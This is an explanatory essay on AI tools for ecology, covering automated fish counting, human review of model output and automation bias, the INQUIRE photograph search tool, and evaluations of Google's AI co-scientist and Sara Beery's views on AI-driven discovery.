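Fisheries staff told the researchers that two people's counts typically differ by about 10 percent. The model met that standard on the Klamath once it had trained on video from there. Local labels helped much less on the Eel, where the fish look small and are far from the sonar. These results come from single training runs, and some sites had few fish. Every test clip also contains at least one crossing, whereas most river video contains no fish, so the test could miss many of the false alarms staff would face.

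### How well people check

One objection to having people check a model's output is that the work takes a lot of staff time. Van Horn and colleagues point out that a model can help staff confirm the fish it has found, but staff still have to search for the ones it missed.

A system can save people time by giving them only the hardest cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, designed one that removes empty pictures from Snapshot Serengeti and gives people the 1 percent with the least certain predictions. They estimated that this would cut a month's review from 302 hours to about three, assuming people spend ten seconds on every picture. If the easy ones took one second each, as the researchers also suggest, reviewing every picture would take about 33 hours, so the saving would be closer to 90 percent than 99.

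However, this kind of review misses the model's confident errors. In a test set of about 150,000 pictures, the system passed roughly 1,300 to people. The model was 97.8 percent accurate on the rest, which implies about 3,000 mistakes that nobody would see. Staff would also need to check a random sample of the confident answers.

People may also defer to the machine. Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether 80 difficult pictures contained an animal. They chose the pictures so that the model classified half of them correctly. Participants were 58.4 percent accurate when they saw no information about the model. When they learned only that the model had passed the picture to a person, their accuracy rose to 61.9 percent, perhaps because they looked harder.

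Seeing the model's answer made people less accurate overall. When they saw only that answer and it was wrong, their accuracy was 41.9 percent, worse than guessing. A wrong answer lowered accuracy by 8.7 points compared with no information, while a right answer raised it by 5.1. People tended to find the same pictures difficult as the model did, so they saw its wrong answers when they were least sure of their own judgment.

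Most participants were not experts, and the researchers don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other data or levels of skill. Still, the result is a reason to have people record their own judgment before they see the model's. ElephantBook partly does this, since someone codes the elephant's features before the ranked list appears. But a ranger could still accept the top candidate because of its rank. The project could test for this by occasionally leaving the right elephant off the list and counting how often rangers choose another one anyway. On a salmon river, staff could count the fish in the sampled video before they see the model's boxes.

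## Foundation models: the INQUIRE search tool and Google's AI co-scientist

The elephant and salmon systems each perform one task. To study something else, such as what birds eat in winter, a team would normally collect hundreds or thousands of labelled examples and train a new model. Beery's more recent work skips that step by using a foundation model, which lets a scientist search existing photographs by typing a phrase.

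### Searching 300 million photographs

INQUIRE, a tool from Beery's lab, searches iNaturalist, a website where volunteers upload pictures of wildlife and help each other identify the species. The pictures often show more than the labeled species. In her TED talk *How AI is unearthing hidden scientific knowledge* (2025), Beery gave the example of a photograph labeled "Grant's zebra". It shows three zebras, each recognizable by its stripes, along with wildebeest, the local vegetation and an oxpecker, a bird that eats ticks.

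Finding such details by hand is slow. *INQUIRE-Search* (Vendrow, Chae and colleagues, 2025) cites a study whose researchers reviewed about 48,000 iNaturalist observations to find 159 of predation involving rove beetles. Beery calculated in the talk that looking at all 300 million pictures for one second each would take forty years of full-time work.

With INQUIRE, an ecologist first splits a question into search phrases. For a question about diet, one phrase might be "American robin with invertebrate in its mouth". The ecologist can also limit the search to a species, place or month. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, turns the phrase into a list of numbers, q. It has already turned every photograph into a list of the same length, x. The tool then ranks the photographs by

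cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖),

which is higher the more closely the two lists, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. The model learned from pictures paired with text, so it gives similar lists to a picture and a phrase that describes it. Finally, the ecologist looks through the top of the ranking, marks the real matches and exports them with their dates and locations for analysis.

A search takes less than half a second on a computer about as powerful as a laptop, because the model processes each photograph only once, in advance. A generative model such as the one behind ChatGPT would often have to process the pictures again for every question. The search tool fits Beery's preference for small systems over large generative ones, but only the searches need so little computing. Someone still had to train the vision-language model, which has 878 million parameters, and then run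 it on 300 million images.

### The bird-diet example

In the talk, Beery said a collaborator had used INQUIRE to compare birds' summer and winter diets in about three hours. She said another team had spent 1,560 hours assembling data by hand for a similar study, and that the results matched almost perfectly.

The published version covers five species, seven kinds of food and two seasons. A reviewer looked at up to 500 pictures for each combination and kept those that clearly showed food in the bird's bill. Vendrow and colleagues chose species with well-known diets so they could compare the results with SAviTraits, a database of published bird diets. The general patterns agreed, though not perfectly. Seeds made up 50 percent of the red-bellied woodpecker's diet in the photographs and 40 percent in the database. The search found almost no usable pictures for two species, the ancient murrelet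 and the gray-cheeked thrush.

Beery also told the audience that American tree sparrows depend heavily on insects in summer and eat none in winter. The paper's appendix lists 83 usable winter pictures of the sparrow but only one from summer, so her claim about summer must rest on other evidence. The main text gives a total of 188 pictures and doesn't explain the difference. Her claim about winter is also too strong, because even if the 83 pictures were a random sample and none showed an insect, insects could still make up three or four percent of the birds' diet.

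Comparing 1,560 hours with three makes INQUIRE look 520 times faster, which is probably misleading. Beery did not name the other team. If she meant the SAviTraits team, their database covers more than 10,000 species, while the INQUIRE search covered five. The three hours are also hard to reconcile with the published method. Reviewing 500 pictures for every combination would mean looking at 35,000 pictures, which would take almost ten hours at one second each. The reviewer may have scanned them faster, or Beery may have been describing a smaller trial.

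A fairer measure is how many useful pictures a person finds among a given number inspected. Vendrow and colleagues compared their tool with iNaturalist's own filters and keyword search, and concluded that it was 3 to 25 times more efficient. The November 2025 abstract, reproduced in Ohio State University's *EEOB Publication* (2025), had claimed only that the tool took "a fraction of the time". Here are some of the results:

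| Target | Useful pictures with INQUIRE | Useful pictures with iNaturalist's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Young conifers after a Colorado wildfire | 45 of 100 | 6 of 200 |
| Young deciduous trees after the same fire | 78 of 112 | 19 of 200 |
| Humpback whale tails clear enough to identify | 153 of 200 | 42 of 200 |
| Milkweed emerging in spring | 45 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| Milkweed in flower | 169 of 200 | 196 of 200 |

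The tool helps most when volunteers rarely record the feature a scientist wants. Volunteers often mark plants as flowering, so the ordinary filter did better than the tool for milkweed flowers.

### Expert questions that models miss

Before building the search tool, Beery and others tested how well vision-language models answer experts' queries. For *INQUIRE*, Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) interviewed specialists in fields such as birds, insects and forestry and collected 250 queries answerable from a picture alone. Annotators then labelled 194,334 images from a set of five million and found about 33,000 matches.

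The main score was average precision over the first 50 results, which is 100 when relevant pictures fill the top of every ranking. SigLIP, the model the search tool now uses, scored 34.2. It did much better at putting at least one relevant picture near the top. That could make a user overconfident, because a search whose first result is right may still miss most of the other relevant pictures.

A larger model can improve the order of the results. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, re-sorted the first 100 pictures from another search model, the score rose from 33.3 to 43.7. Newer models would probably sort them better, but even a perfect order would have scored only 65.6, because many of the relevant pictures were not among those 100.

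The hardest queries were about life stages, such as an immature bald eagle or a cicada shedding its exoskeleton. Models also performed poorly on queries with scientific terms. One query was for axanthism in a green frog, a mutation that limits yellow pigment and makes the frog look blue. A model that hasn't learned the word may rank ordinary green frogs above blue ones. An ecologist can search for a blue frog instead, but must first notice that the original results are poor.

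BioCLIP, the specialized predecessor of the BioCLIP 2 model tested on camera traps, scored 5.0, while a general OpenAI model of the same size scored 10.4. BioCLIP had trained mainly on species names, which helped it identify species but not recognize behaviour or surroundings.

The benchmark may also make the models look better than they are. For queries that a species label couldn't narrow down, annotators checked only the pictures one model ranked highly, and continued until at least 100 in a row were irrelevant. They kept a query only if they were confident they had found the vast majority of matches, but they could still have missed relevant pictures that the model ranked very low.

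### What the photographs leave out

Checking the results removes false matches, but it can't replace the pictures that the search missed or that nobody took. Suppose an ecologist uses the verified pictures to estimate how much of a bird's diet consists of food i. The estimate will be

dᵢvᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼvⱼrⱼ,

where d is how often the bird eats a food, v is the chance that someone uploads a picture clearly showing it, and r is the chance that the search brings that picture to the reviewer. The estimate is right only if v and r are about the same for every food. If robins eat fruit and worms equally often, and people photograph both equally, but the search finds 80 percent of the fruit pictures and 40 percent of the worm pictures, fruit will appear to make up 67 percent of the diet.

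Photographers favour accessible places and striking animals, which can distort the results at least as much. There was only one usable summer picture of American tree sparrows, perhaps because they spend the summer in the far north of Canada and Alaska, where few people live. After the Colorado fire, the search found most young trees in lightly burned areas. This agrees with earlier research, but Vendrow and colleagues warn that people may also have taken fewer pictures in severely burned areas because those were harder to reach.

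Some of this bias is correctable. To compare bird deaths in Boston and rural Massachusetts, the researchers divided each month's count of dead birds by the total number of observations, giving a rate R. They then calculated

index = log₂(R / average monthly R),

so an index of 1 means twice the site's usual rate. Both places had high rates during the autumn migration. Dividing by the number of observations corrects for months when people upload more pictures, but not for months when carcasses are easier to find. In the countryside, for instance, scavengers remove dead birds, and thin winter vegetation makes the remaining ones more visible.

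The researchers did not measure how many relevant pictures their searches missed. They considered standard accuracy measures infeasible because nobody had labelled the whole collection. A random sample of the unchecked pictures would give a rough estimate. Suppose a search finds 300 pictures of robins feeding and leaves 20,000 robin pictures unchecked. If a reviewer checks a random 500 of those and finds 10 feeding birds, the search probably missed about 400, more than half of the relevant pictures, with a plausible range of 150 to 650. Random sampling is of little use for very rare behaviours or rare species.

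Vendrow and colleagues recommend treating search results as hypotheses, because the pictures are not a representative sample. INQUIRE is therefore well suited to finding examples and possible fieldwork sites, but less reliable for estimating how common something is.

### Beery's doubts about Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced a different kind of discovery tool in February 2025. Its AI co-scientist uses a language model in several roles to propose research hypotheses, criticize them and debate which are better. It ranks them with Elo ratings, a system from chess, in which a hypothesis rated R_A should beat one rated R_B with probability

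1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 200 points therefore corresponds to winning about 76 percent of debates. According to an article in Stuff by a computing dean at RMIT University in Australia, the ratings agreed quite well with human experts' preferences. But the ratings measure how good a hypothesis looks, so scientists still need an experiment to find out whether it is true.

In March 2025, Beery told the news site TechCrunch that Google's AI co-scientist seemed unlikely to see serious use and that she wasn't sure scientists wanted a system for generating hypotheses, as Futurism reported. Lana Sinapayen, an AI researcher at Sony, said demand might be low because generating hypotheses is the most enjoyable part of the job for many scientists. MIT News quotes Beery telling TechCrunch that "most science isn't possible to do entirely virtually", because researchers often have to collect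 new data and do experiments.

When TED Radio Hour asked her about the co-scientist that November, Beery said she did not want to pick on one tool. She objected more broadly to computer scientists' overconfidence in AI, which some people call "tech-saviorism", and said that "hard problems are hard for a reason". Four years earlier she had made a similar argument about exaggerated claims for conservation technology. She could have used the same caution in her own comparison of three hours with 1,560.

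### What the co-scientist has achieved since

Google argues that scientists face too much information to find the best ideas without help. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the search for hypotheses as a significant bottleneck. In May 2026, it published its research on the system, now called Co-Scientist, in *Nature* and opened a version to individual researchers.

In the best-known test, Co-Scientist proposed 30 existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists narrowed the list, and researchers tested five in the laboratory. Three showed some positive results. This is evidence that the system can suggest useful experiments. However, five drugs are too few to estimate its success rate, which could be from about 15 to 95 percent. The specialists' choices also contributed to the result, and the researchers did not compare Co-Scientist with existing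 software for finding new uses for drugs. The tests used cell lines, and Nature Asia notes that the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

Co-Scientist also proposed a mechanism by which bacteria acquire genes. Researchers had already found this mechanism in experiments they had not yet published, so they could check the answer immediately. The system also suggested drugs for liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said in 2025 that these drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, is still using the system to look for treatments, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026).

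Beery's doubt about demand now looks weaker, since some scientists are using such tools in serious research, but a few examples don't show that demand is widespread. The tools also create work as well as saving it. In the University of Melbourne's *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science*, researchers say they could explore their data faster but were sometimes overwhelmed by the amount of output. They still had to decide how to handle missing data and separate real findings from noise. Speakers at an event held by the research institute Ai2 said that AI systems don't reliably have the "scientific taste" to tell an interesting result from a trivial one.

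Her point about physical experiments still holds, although AI now helps with more of the work around them. Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposes drugs, analyses the laboratory results and suggests what to test next. Commenting on both systems, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine described "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step" (Clinical Laboratory International). People still ran the experiments and overrode several of Robin's proposals. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that evidence for a complete cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

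Zitnik attributes much of the difficulty to the time and money needed to check answers. In mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer almost at once, AI systems have made rapid progress on problems that had been open for decades. A biomedical test is slow and expensive and may give only a partial answer. Ecology can be even harder, because a hypothesis about how a forest recovers from fire may take decades of observations to test. INQUIRE avoids part of this problem by searching for evidence that already exists, and an ecologist can check in about a second whether a photograph shows a robin eating a worm.

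More hypotheses are useful only if scientists can test them. When they can test only a few, a system that reliably picked the best five ideas out of 30 would be valuable. Nobody has yet shown that Co-Scientist does this better than the alternatives, and the leukaemia test could not show whether it does.

### From labelling to discovery

In her Winter/Spring 2026 essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Beery describes how her work has moved from "AI-assisted labeling to AI-enabled discovery". Ten years earlier she was building models for fixed tasks, such as naming the species in a camera trap picture. She now aims to help scientists explore large databases, find patterns and combine different kinds of data. The main change is that an ecologist using INQUIRE can think of a new category in the middle of a study, rather than relying on those a developer fixed before training a species classifier.

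Beery still thinks people should check the output, and she calls full autonomy error-prone. The ecologist who confirms a feeding robin does much the same job as the ranger who confirms an elephant. But open-ended search is harder to evaluate, because a developer can't prepare a labelled test set for every question someone might ask.

In Beery's vision of ecology in 2035, AI helps to test hypotheses, review literature and write software. This is more ambitious than her comments on the co-scientist might suggest, but it doesn't contradict them, because she does not mention AI generating hypotheses and she leaves creativity to the scientists. Kohli (2026), writing about research at Google DeepMind in the same issue, looks forward to AI agents that generate new hypotheses.

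Beery argues that the biggest obstacle in ecology is a shortage of the right data, not of computing power or better algorithms. AI can find patterns in existing observations, she writes, but it can't reliably create information that doesn't exist. For example, a model can use an unsurveyed forest's climate and vegetation to predict which animals live there, but someone still has to visit the forest to check the prediction. In the TED talk, she cited an estimate that scientists have observed only 2 million of the world's 10 million species. A search of existing photographs may uncover a few of the rest, but most will require new fieldwork.

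Beery warns that computing power, training and large standardized databases are concentrated in technologically advanced regions, while many of the places richest in species are in developing countries. Scientists in wealthy countries could then have too much influence over which questions researchers ask and which species they protect. INQUIRE's code is open source, so a local group with modest hardware can search its own photographs without giving them to an outside company. The group still needs money and staff to collect the photographs and check the results.
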